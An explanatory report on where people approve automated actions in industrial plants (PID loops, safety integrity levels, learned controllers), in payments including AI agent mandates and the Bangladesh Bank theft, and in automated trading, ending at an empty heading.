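Continuous industrial processes, such as refining oil, making chemicals and treating water, run mostly without an operator's consent to individual actions. Operators approve targets, such as a temperature or the level in a tank, and controllers adjust the valves and pumps to reach them. People still give prior approval for starting a process, bypassing its protection or changing its control program. In the past decade, a few companies have also given direct control of equipment to software that learned from data or simulation how to run it.

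### The layers of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue Model, which ranks equipment from the machinery at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other agencies. The last column gives the usual division of work.

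| Level | Equipment | What people usually do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, motors | Technicians maintain them and occasionally work them by hand |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run one machine or process | Engineers write the programs; nobody approves single outputs |
| 2: local supervisory systems | Control-room screens and the software behind them | Operators change setpoints, answer alarms, start and stop equipment |
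| 3: site systems | Production scheduling, stored plant data | Supervisors and engineers plan work and review performance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, accounts, company-wide analysis | Managers decide how much to produce |

People normally act at level 2, where an operator watches a summary of hundreds of measurements and occasionally changes a setpoint. The controllers at level 1 calculate what each valve must do. A decision at a higher level covers more actions. If a manager raises output by 5% on Monday morning, the operators enter perhaps a dozen new setpoints, and the valves move thousands of times before evening. According to CISA, plants typically use large language models only at levels 4 and 5, while machine learning at the lower levels consists mostly of predictive models.

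### How one feedback loop works

A feedback loop measures a result, compares it with a setpoint and adjusts equipment to close the gap. The commonest kind is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, traces to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. Its formula is:

u = u₀ + Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here u is the controller's output, u₀ is its normal value, and e is the error, meaning the setpoint minus the measurement. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, the error accumulated over time, and how fast the error is changing.

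A water tank might have a floor area of 10 square metres and a setpoint of 2 metres. Customers draw 50 litres a second, and the inlet valve, which is 50% open, lets in the same amount. Each extra percentage point of opening adds a litre a second. If demand rises to 60 litres a second, the level starts to fall by about a millimetre a second.

The derivative term reacts first because the error is growing, even though it is still tiny. With Kd at 10 points per centimetre per second, it opens the valve by about 1 point. The proportional term takes over as the level drops. With Kp at 2 points per centimetre, an error of 5 cm would open the valve by the 10 points needed to match demand, so a controller with this term alone would stop the fall but leave the tank 5 cm low for as long as the demand lasted. The integral term removes that remaining error by growing until the error is zero and the valve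 stands at 60%. With Ki at 0.01 points per centimetre-second, the level bottoms out about 3.6 cm low after a little under two minutes and is back within 2 mm of the setpoint after ten minutes.

A level controller that recalculates every second adjusts its valve about 600 times in ten minutes. The operator approved a setpoint of 2 metres, possibly months ago, and can still switch the loop to manual and position the valve directly. The engineer who chose the controller's gains approved how it responds when the level is off the setpoint, which is less visible. If the integral gain (Ki) were ten times higher, the level would swing above and below the setpoint several times before settling, although the operator's screen would show the same setpoint.

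### How predictive control moves many setpoints

A PID loop reacts to an error in one measurement. Model predictive control, often called advanced process control, uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast many measurements together and adjusts the setpoints of many loops before errors appear.

Suppose three tanks share a pumping station, electricity is cheap until six in the morning and demand peaks at seven. The controller uses its model to predict the level in each tank over the next several hours under different pumping plans. It then looks for the plan that minimises

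cost of electricity + w × sum of (changes in setpoints)²

while keeping every tank between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The weight w discourages abrupt changes that would wear out the pumps. The controller sends only the first step of the best plan to the PID loops as new setpoints. A few minutes later it measures the levels again, discards the rest of the old plan and makes a new one, so an error in the forecast has little time to build up.

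With a single control loop, the operator approves a setpoint, such as a tank level of 2 metres. Under predictive control, the operator approves a range, such as 1.5 to 2.5 metres, and the controller moves the setpoint within it without anyone's consent. Engineers choose the controller's model and weight, and the operator can usually switch off the whole controller or remove one tank from its control.

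Yokogawa notes that PID control handles several simultaneous disturbances poorly, as predictive models do rapid vaporisation and large changes in raw materials. When rain suddenly cools a plant, experienced operators may suspend the automation and set the valves themselves. Operators therefore make most of their direct decisions in the conditions that engineers found hardest to model.

### Protective systems and their integrity levels

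Ordinary control sometimes fails, so plants add further defences in a fixed order. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) shows the sequence for a rising measurement such as pressure. At the first threshold, an alarm signals the operator to act. At the next, an automatic system shuts the equipment down. Beyond that, a mechanical device acts without any electronics. The operator can intervene only between the alarm and the automatic shutdown, which needs nobody's approval.

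The automatic layer is a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, a logic unit and final devices such as shut-off valves. Designers often install several sensors and apply a voting rule to their readings. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the system shuts the plant down when any two of three pressure sensors read too high, so one broken sensor cannot block a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one.

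Each safety function, such as closing a valve at high pressure, has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The level sets the permitted average probability that the function will fail when the plant needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give the ranges from the international standard IEC 61508:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure | Typical use |
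|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | Process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | Process shutdown |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Last defence against excess pressure in a pipeline |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Critical railway signalling |

These ranges apply to functions that a plant needs only occasionally. For a function that works continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Functions that cut a risk tenfold or less fall below SIL 1. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance for British safety inspectors, sets out how companies should manage these functions.

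The probability depends on testing as well as on the equipment. In the simplest case, for a single device with hidden faults, it is roughly

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

because a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the interval. A valve that develops a dangerous hidden fault once in 100 years and undergoes a full test every year has a probability of 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. With a test every four years the figure is 0.02, and the same valve drops to SIL 1. A full calculation adds the sensor and the logic unit. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also adjusts for tests that miss some faults and for common causes that disable several devices at once.

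### Why the figures do not cover deliberate interference

All these probabilities describe random hardware failures. Engineers can estimate them because valves of the same type fail at a fairly steady rate, regardless of what the plant is doing. A person or program that interferes deliberately has no such rate and can choose to act when the plant most needs its protection.

Multiplying the failure rates of combined safeguards also underestimates the risk from deliberate interference. Two functions that each fail on one demand in 100 would both fail on one demand in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But someone who has deliberately disabled one safeguard is more likely than chance to disable the next, particularly if the two are alike. Voting among sensors has the same limitation, since it protects against one faulty reading and assumes that the others are genuine.

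De Salis (2021), who helps draft IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, explains in *CYBER and IEC61511* that the current edition requires a security assessment as part of the safety integrity level (SIL) assessment but specifies no method. De Salis judges that there is too little data for anything but a qualitative assessment. A plant can therefore hold a valid SIL 3 certificate for a function without any numerical estimate of that function's resistance to interference. De Salis recommends using different kinds of safeguards, including some that cannot be reached through a network, such as a pressure relief valve. This is sound advice because a spring-operated valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what a computer reports.

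### What still needs a person's yes

Start-up usually needs prior approval because temperatures and flows are far from their normal values, people may still be working on the equipment, and some protective functions cannot operate until the process is running. A supervisor confirms that maintenance has finished, and an operator then starts the sequence. In many plants, the sequence runs automatically but stops at certain points to wait for permission to continue. Interlocks prevent start-up unless certain physical conditions hold, such as a closed drain valve, even if the operator has approved it. In the United States, the federal rule for processes with highly hazardous chemicals also requires a safety review before a company starts a new or significantly modified facility.

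Bypassing a protective system is the second act that people normally approve in advance. Technicians need a bypass to test or repair a sensor without shutting down the plant, but the function gives no protection during that time. Plants therefore tend to require a named person's authorisation, a time limit and a substitute, such as an operator who watches the pressure and stands ready to act. The time limit matters because even 44 hours a year on bypass without a substitute would make the valve in the earlier example unavailable for a further 0.5% of the time, doubling its average probability of failure from 0.005 to 0.01.

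Changes to control logic have the longest-lasting effect. An engineer who edits a level 1 controller's program changes how it will act from then on, and so approves many later actions at once. Usually a second engineer reviews the change, someone tests it away from the live process, and the people responsible for operations authorise it. The American rule requires written procedures for changes, including who must authorise them, but exempts like-for-like replacements. Lundteigen and Rausand list managing bypasses and analysing modifications among the routine tasks over a protective system's life of 10 to 20 years.

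Engineers can easily change a system when they mean only to repair it. De Salis describes an unnamed British plant where a safety controller failed at a weekend. The maintenance engineer replaced it with another manufacturer's controller that had the same SIL 2 certificate. A week later, a government inspector asked how he had altered the interval between tests to suit the new controller. He had not known that he needed to. He thought he had only replaced a part, but he had also changed an operating limit that other people had approved.

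Shutting down an industrial process rarely requires an operator's consent. Automatic systems can stop most processes immediately, and people then decide whether to restart them. This works well when stopping is safe, but less well for a waterworks or a hospital's air supply, where a shutdown can itself cause harm.

### Learned controllers in chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa distinguishes three ways to use AI in a plant, each with a different kind of approval. The software can suggest setpoints for an operator to enter, so the operator still approves each change in advance. It can enter the setpoints itself and let existing control loops move the valves. Or it can position the valves directly.

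Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR tested AI software that directly controlled the valves on a distillation column in Japan from 17 January to 21 February 2022, for 840 hours without a break. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points, and the software had to hold the liquid level and product quality while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID nor predictive control had managed this part of the plant, so operators had been deciding the valve positions themselves. The companies trained the software on a simulator and compared its choices with past operating data. They then checked it against live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them before connecting it to the valves. The existing interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed in place, and staff had a plan for an AI malfunction. All the product met the specification, and people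 basically only had to monitor the process.

JSR's rubber business, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it had run for almost a year through outside temperature changes of about 40°C, and that the same model still worked after maintenance had modified the plant. It used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam previously needed to hold the liquid level. This comparison does not measure how the software would perform against a conventional controller on a task that a conventional controller could handle.

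A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated learned controllers run acid gas removal. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the system was introduced in three phases and initially cut the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, by 10% to 15%, and electricity use by about 5%. Operators also intervened by hand much less often. The detailed evaluation was still under way at the time, and all three accounts come from the supplier. They establish that learned software has controlled hazardous processes for long periods, but they include no count of how often an interlock acted or an operator took over, which would be the most useful figures for judging whether the standing approval was wise.

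### Cooling systems and the difficulty of writing limits

In two years, operators at Google's data centres went from approving each cooling change to giving software standing approval to make them. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators reviewed and entered. By 2018 the software was applying its choices directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations useful but too laborious to carry out, and asked whether they could get the savings without that work.

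Every five minutes, Google's software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use and discards those in which it has low confidence. It checks the best action against limits that the operators wrote, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time and return to the older rules. Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Google kept the limits narrow at first and planned to widen them.

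*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the public documents might equally describe predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, weaken this doubt in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by describing their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. The label makes little difference to the question of approval, since under either description operators consented to limits and not to individual actions.

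Luo and colleagues give the fullest account of what writing such limits involves. They tested their system for three months each at a university and a building with shops, flats and a clinic, alternating daily with Trane's existing controller. Every five minutes, the software chose 12 settings, including setpoints and which machines to run. It saved 9% of energy at the university and 13% at the other site, according to the survey, and kept occupants about as comfortable as before.

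The facility managers had to state 59 limits on the software's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. They could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but had never needed to list them all in advance. Some combinations of limits left the software with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's controller violated them as well. The engineers could guarantee the 59 limits on actions because the software discarded any option outside them, but the 24 limits on measurements held only as far as its predictions were correct. They could therefore guarantee that the software would never set the chiller below a given temperature, but not that the water would never become too warm.

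### Water treatment

Water companies have begun to use learned controllers more recently. In the Canadian town of Drayton Valley, a pilot system adjusted chemical dosing automatically throughout the day. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports possible reductions of 13% in chemical use and 15% in water wasted on cleaning filters. The controller ran a small plant inside the town's treatment works, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* (2020). *ISL Adapt*, by Amii, one of the research partners, adds that the treated water went into the sewer while the team experimented. This was sensible, but it means the early trials did not test whether anyone would trust the software with drinking water.

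In June 2026, RLCore launched RLTune, a commercial product that runs on top of a plant's existing control system and adjusts chemical doses, pumps and air blowers. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, co-founder Martha White said that no operator has time to change a dose every five minutes. Operators can take over at any moment. Her colleague Ganesh Rao said they might do so when a football game is about to push up demand, because the software does not know about the game. Rao expected one customer to save 15% to 20% on its electricity bill, based on a simulation.

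Much of the research is at a similar stage. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of water treatment with filtering membranes, finds that many studies test learned controllers only on mathematical models, which leave out ageing membranes and faulty sensors. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a sewage digester on 2.7 years of simulated operation. Some physical tests have been done on a small scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Water Level Control*, a learned controller on a hobbyist's circuit board tracked the water level in a tank 22% more accurately than a PID loop.

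Some plants are designed so that software cannot control them directly. *Development and deployment of data driven optimization models* describes full-scale wastewater plants that send data to optimisation software over a one-way connection. The software cannot send commands back over that connection, so staff have to carry out its recommendations.

### Software that decides whether to restart a process

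The controllers above try to run a process well. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) instead trained software to decide whether to interrupt a process because an intruder may have tampered with it. Security guidelines for operational technology (OT) mostly leave that decision to people. Le and Stadler, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, used an emulated network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two simulated water tanks, so no physical plant was involved.

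Every 30 seconds the software receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process or reset everything. No person approves the choice, but people approved the table of penalties behind it. The penalty is 10 points for each period a process is corrupted, 3 for resetting a process, 2 for resetting a computer and 12 for resetting everything. Over a single period, resetting a tank process has the lower expected penalty once the chance of corruption exceeds 30%. Lowering the penalty for that reset from 3 to 1 would reduce the threshold to 10%.

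In 20 test runs against each of three kinds of intruder, the best version performed almost as well as software that could see everything the intruder did. As Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, its estimates relied on a model of how the intruder behaves. A real defender might not have such a model.

Restarting a process in a working plant requires all the checks that normally precede a start-up. The cost table reduces those checks to a fixed 3 points, whether the tank is idle or supplying a town. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety and plan to add safety constraints in tests on an industrial testbed. Pogorelec suggests showing operators the estimated probability that each computer is compromised, a more modest use that a plant could adopt sooner. The operator would then still decide whether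 to restart.

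## Which payments go through without anyone approving them?

Bank staff approve very few everyday payments individually. The payer consents by tapping a card or pressing a button, and programs at the banks and payment networks then decide whether to carry out the payment. Direct debits and subscriptions need no action from the payer on the day, because the payer gave permission earlier. Bank staff mostly handle exceptions, such as a payment with missing details or a possible match with a sanctions list. Staff at companies and banks also approve large payments before sending them.

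A plant operator can usually stop a process at any time while it runs, but the sender of a payment cannot cancel it after a point called finality and can only ask for the money back. How long people have before finality depends heavily on the type of payment.

| | Card purchase | Instant transfer in euros | Large interbank transfer in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who consents | Cardholder | Payer | One employee enters it, another releases it |
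| What decides whether it goes ahead | The card issuer's program | Programs at both banks | The sending bank's programs, with staff for exceptions, then the central bank's system |
| Time taken | A second or two | At most ten seconds | Seconds after release, or hours if a check holds it |
| When banks settle | Usually one to three days later | Within the same ten seconds | Immediately |
| Can the payer get the money back? | Often, through a dispute within about 120 days | Usually only if the recipient agrees | Only if the recipient agrees |

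### From instruction to finality

When a shopper taps a card, the shop's bank sends a request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank's program checks that the card is genuine, the customer has enough money or credit, and the purchase does not look fraudulent. If the issuing bank's computers don't respond in time, the network can approve or decline the payment itself, within limits that the bank set beforehand. Visa processed 233.8 billion transactions in the year to September 2024, or about 640 million a day.

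When the cardholder's bank authorises a card payment, it only reserves the money. Visa's rulebook (2024) treats authorisation, clearing and settlement as separate stages. In clearing, the shop's bank submits the final amount, and in settlement the banks pay each other what they owe. If the cardholder wins a dispute weeks later, the shop's bank sends the money back as a new payment rather than cancelling the settlement, and usually recovers it from the shop.

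An instant transfer has no such delay. The payer approves the amount and the recipient. The payer's bank then checks the account and reserves the money, and the recipient's bank accepts or rejects the payment. If it accepts, the banks settle and the recipient can spend the money at once. The payer's bank can still ask for a mistaken or fraudulent payment back, but the recipient may refuse or may already have spent it.

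Large transfers get the most human approval before they start and are the hardest to recall afterwards. At a company or bank, they typically go through dual control, in which one employee enters the payment and a second, with a separate login, checks and releases it. Software prevents the same person from doing both, and many firms require a third approval above a certain amount. Dual control catches a mistake only if the second person notices it, which did not happen when Citigroup mistakenly paid out almost $900 million in 2020.

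After release, the sending bank's programs check the payment and pass it to a settlement system such as Fedwire, which the US Federal Reserve runs. Fedwire moves the money from one bank's account at the Federal Reserve to another's, and the transfer is then final. Nobody at the Federal Reserve approves transfers individually. Fedwire carried about 210 million of them in 2024, with an average value of more than $5 million.

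### What programs check instead of people

In straight-through processing, a payment goes from instruction to settlement without anyone retyping or correcting it. This depends on complete data in a predictable format. If an account number is missing or a bank's name does not match its code, the payment goes to a queue for an employee to correct. In July 2025 the Federal Reserve moved Fedwire to a message format with separate fields for items such as names, streets and towns, so that software has to infer less.

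Central banks publish the number and value of payments, but they do not seem to publish the share that a person reviewed. Banks sometimes report a straight-through rate, which is the share of payments that ran without correction. That rate includes transfers that two employees approved beforehand as well as card purchases that no employee saw, so it can't be used to work out how many payments a person reviewed.

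Fraud scoring shows why people can review only a small share of payments. A model estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent from details such as the amount, the location, the device and the customer's past spending. Visa said in 2019 that its model checked up to 500 such details in about a millisecond. Managers at the issuing bank set the score above which the program declines a purchase, and so give standing approval to purchases that score below it.

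Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent (these figures are invented). Its model flags 90 of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones, or about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of flagged payments are fraudulent. At five minutes each, reviewing all 5,090 would take 424 hours, a full day's work for more than 50 people. Many card issuers instead decline the purchase or send a message asking the cardholder whether it is genuine. The cardholder usually knows and can answer in seconds, so asking them is a better review than most employees could give.

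Sanctions screening relies more on staff. A program compares the names in a payment with government lists of people, companies and ships that banks may not deal with. It has to flag near matches because spellings vary, and this produces many false alerts. The program holds a flagged ordinary transfer until an employee has compared details such as addresses and dates of birth and approved the payment. Employees see only the payments the program flags.

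### The ten-second limit

A 2024 EU regulation requires banks to deliver instant payments within ten seconds, at any hour on any day. Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive such payments by 9 January 2025 and send them by 9 October 2025. Ten seconds is too short for an employee to examine a doubtful payment, so a program that once passed such payments to a person now has to accept or reject them itself.

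The regulation moves several checks outside those ten seconds. Before the payer confirms a transfer, the payer's bank must compare the recipient's name with the account number and report a match, a near match or a mismatch. The payer can go ahead whatever the result. If the bank fails to provide this check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the payer. Customers can also set a limit per payment or per day, which a program applies.

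Sanctions checks changed more. Banks must check their customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after the EU adds a name. They may not repeat that check on the payer and recipient during an instant transfer. According to the regulation's preamble, screening each payment had flagged many transfers, the vast majority wrongly, and banks had to reject them because they had no time to investigate. An employee can now spend hours examining a possible match with a customer's name before any payment depends on the result. This is a sensible use of people's time, but if a bank wrongly clears a customer, it will then let all of that customer's instant payments through.

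The United States has two instant payment networks, which banks join voluntarily. The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, started RTP in 2017, and the Federal Reserve started FedNow in July 2023. RTP carried about 343 million payments in 2024 and FedNow about 1.5 million. Both raised their limits to $10 million per payment in 2025, nearly twice the average Fedwire transfer, though banks can set lower limits for their customers. A bank can therefore no longer judge from the amount alone whether it will have time to reconsider a payment.

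FedNow lets people intervene in some payments. A receiving bank that needs more time, for example to examine a possible sanctions match, can accept a payment without making the money available to the recipient. In Britain, since October 2024, a sending bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold a payment for up to four business days while it contacts the customer or investigates. Under both arrangements, most payments still go through quickly and people review only the few that software flags, so they can miss a suspicious payment if the software doesn't flag it.

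### The Bangladesh Bank transfers

In February 2016, thieves posing as Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, sent 35 payment instructions totaling $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the bank's dollar account. The instructions arrived through Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, and passed its authentication. This check confirmed which institution the messages came from, but could not establish whether anyone there with the authority to pay had approved them.

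| Instructions | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four, to accounts in the Philippines | $81 million | The New York Fed paid them, and recipients withdrew most of the money |
| One, to an account in Sri Lanka | $20 million | The New York Fed paid it, but banks further along the route questioned it and the money came back |
| Thirty others | $850 million | Screening held them, staff reviewed them, and the New York Fed did not pay |

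The Sri Lankan payment failed because somebody noticed a misspelling of "foundation" in the recipient's name. The 30 others were stopped largely by luck. The address of the Philippine branch included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The match was false, but it led employees to look at the instructions, and they found other reasons to be suspicious.

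A false alert therefore saved far more money than the thieves obtained. This is a weak argument for keeping false alerts, since a filter for payments unusual for a central bank could have stopped the same instructions for a better reason. But it suggests that a bank that makes its sanctions screening more accurate also needs another way to pick out strange payments, because its employees will see fewer payments by accident.

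People had little chance to recover the $81 million after the New York Fed paid it. The Fed's questions reached Dhaka during the Bangladeshi weekend, and Bangladesh Bank's requests to stop the payments reached Manila on a public holiday. The Philippine authorities returned about $15 million later that year.

### How an AI agent receives permission to pay

An AI agent making a payment chooses what to buy and sometimes whom to pay before any of the checks above begin. The payment networks have responded by recording what the customer allowed the agent to do. Most of their schemes are at an early stage. Visa, for example, runs a programme in which banks test agent payments using live cards and real merchants.

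The most detailed public rules are in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification that Google started. It records permission in two signed documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. In "direct" mode, the customer gives prior approval after seeing the exact basket and price. In "autonomous" mode, the customer gives standing approval by approving a set of limits, and the agent later signs for a particular purchase within them.

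Suppose a customer allows an agent to spend up to £90 on running shoes by Friday. On Wednesday the agent finds a pair for £85. It sends the shop the limits the customer signed and the purchase it signed itself, and the shop's program checks that the purchase is within the limits. The provider of the customer's payment details makes a similar check before releasing them. AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run these checks and to display the limits for the customer to sign. A £95 purchase would fail the check, whatever reason the agent gave.

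AP2 also recommends that permission expire as soon as the task allows. An agent may not reuse a permission for another purchase unless the previous attempt was rejected, so it cannot spend the full £90 at each of several shops. These rules cover only the limits the customer stated. A shop's program can verify a price or a date, but not whether the customer would have liked the shoes.

Visa and Mastercard attach the limits to the card credentials. Visa issues a token, a substitute for the card number, that only one customer's agent can use. The customer confirms the instruction with a passkey, a login stored on a phone or computer. According to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card*, customers can set spending limits, restrict the types of shop and require the agent to ask before certain purchases. The last option works like the escalation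 triggers that developers use for coding agents.

Mastercard has a similar token for its Agent Pay programme. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay explained*, a supplier's guide, lists a maximum spend per session, permitted merchants and a time limit among the token's settings. According to the guide, the network checks these settings before it approves a payment. A limit per session caps total spending only if the number of sessions is also limited. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes as linking the customer's identity, the instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record.

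### Who bears the loss

Signed records can show what a customer permitted, but they do not settle who bears the loss when the agent does something the customer did not expect. The AP2 specification does not cover how disputes are resolved. Ashfords, a British law firm, points out in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that the hardest cases are those in which the agent acts within a broad permission. It might pay a real invoice twice, or pay one that matches a purchase order even though the customer disputes the goods. Customers would be discouraged from using agents if they had to bear every such loss, but the service could become too expensive to offer if the provider did.

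Card rules have traditionally distinguished payments that the cardholder starts from those that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement. A payment made by an agent fits neither description well, as the law firm FBT Gibbons explains in *The payment infrastructure layer*. The customer is absent when the agent buys and may never have dealt with the shop.

Visa introduced explicit rules for payments started by AI agents on 18 April 2026, Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. The rules hold cardholders responsible as if they had started the payment themselves, according to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* by TinyFish, which sells AI agents. TinyFish also reports that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a specific dispute category for an agent's mistakes. Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents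 when FBT Gibbons reviewed them, so banks had to apply its older rules by analogy. Worldpay, a large payment processor, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it is largely unresolved how the merchant, issuer and agent platform divide losses when a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

American law may also leave a gap. Regulation E, which protects consumers in electronic transfers such as debit card payments, defines an unauthorised transfer partly by whether the person who started it had authority. FBT Gibbons reads this to mean that a customer who gave an agent access may have authorised even a purchase they did not want. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that credit cards come under different rules and give customers different grounds for dispute. At the conference it covers, an enforcement lawyer from New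 York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the cost on the company best able to fix the software, though the bank or court would first have to establish what the instructions were.

Customers may have even less protection when an agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency. For example, FBT Gibbons says that x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, settles payments instantly and gives the customer no right to reverse them. The issuer of the tokens may be able to freeze them, but usually does so only when a court or the police ask.

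### What regulators have decided

British payment law already allows consent in advance, so an agent does not need its user's approval for each payment. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the security think tank RUSI, argues that the difficulty is deciding what the consent covers. Permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than permission to choose the recipient. If a fraudster deceives the agent, the bank can argue that the customer authorised the payment, which would rule out the refund available for unauthorised payments. Britain also has a refund scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but it defines the fraud as deceiving a consumer and does not clearly cover deceiving software.

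In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a July 2026 consultation, HM Treasury acknowledges that payment rules predate AI and asks whether those on authentication, consent and liability need to change. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication, normally two separate proofs of identity, when a user starts an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). A person can provide these proofs when setting an AI agent's limits. The consultation leaves open, among other points, whether that is enough for a purchase the agent makes three weeks later.

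The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, published its expectations on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. It is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to moving money, borrowing or investing, according to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Some of these products may need the regulator's authorisation before launch, and others may need it later as they gain new abilities. Firms that use agents, and their senior managers, keep their legal obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The regulator can therefore hold them responsible, but these obligations don't determine whether the customer gets a refund.

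The FCA also plans a framework covering an agent's identity, delegated authority, accountability and payment execution, as PYMNTS reported in *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 report for the FCA, concludes that full autonomy is unlikely to fit current rules or be acceptable to the British public. It recommends that the regulator use its own AI tools to watch for risks across the financial system, because thousands of agents could together cause trouble even if each stays within its customer's limits.

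## Who approves an automated trade?

Nobody approves most automated trades one by one. People at a trading firm approve the strategy, its limits and each software release, and the program then sends orders under that approval. Computers at the broker and the exchange check each order against limits that other people set. People mostly give case-by-case approval for exceptions, such as overriding a blocked order or restarting a stopped program.

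### From the trading program to the exchange

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares priced at about $50 each. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund's trader gives the order to a broker's algorithm with three limits: finish by four o'clock, make up no more than 10% of trading in the share, and never sell below $48. The algorithm splits this "parent order" into about 2,500 "child orders" of perhaps 200 shares each, and chooses the time and price of each one. The trader has approved only the parent order and its three limits, but can cancel whatever remains unsold.

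Each child order then goes through the broker's pre-trade checks. A program compares the order's price with the latest market price and its size with a maximum, looks for duplicates, and checks whether the order would push the customer's total over a credit limit. This usually takes millionths of a second. If the order passes, the exchange runs its own checks and matches it with a buyer.

High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell very quickly with their own money, often have no parent order. The program determines when to trade, within position and loss limits that people set. In the EU, someone designated by senior management must authorise each new or substantially changed algorithm. In the United States, the people mainly responsible for designing an algorithm must register as securities traders, much as if they placed the orders themselves.

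### How much trading is automated

Estimates of the automated share of trading depend heavily on the definition. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, studied 100 European shares in May 2013. High-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded when ESMA counted only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, and 43% when it identified firms by how quickly they changed or cancelled orders. The table adds figures from the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and a committee at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

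| Market | Automated share | What the figure counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | About 55% of volume | High-frequency trading | 2016 estimate |
| European shares | 24% or 43% of value | High-frequency trading, by firm or by speed | 2013 data |
| US currency futures | About 80% of volume | Trades with an automated order on at least one side | 2012–2014 data |
| US interest-rate futures | About 67% of volume | The same | 2012–2014 data |
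| Currencies for immediate delivery | 10% to 20% of volume | Orders that execution algorithms carry out | 2020 estimate |
| US government bonds on electronic platforms between dealers | About 60% of volume | Firms that trade their own money, mostly by program | 2019 data |

The futures figures look higher partly because they count a trade as automated if at least one side is. If half of all orders were automated and orders were matched at random, 75% of trades would have an automated order on at least one side. The currency figure is low partly because it leaves out the programs that banks use to quote prices. All these counts are several years old, and the shares are probably higher now.

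### What the rules require before a trade

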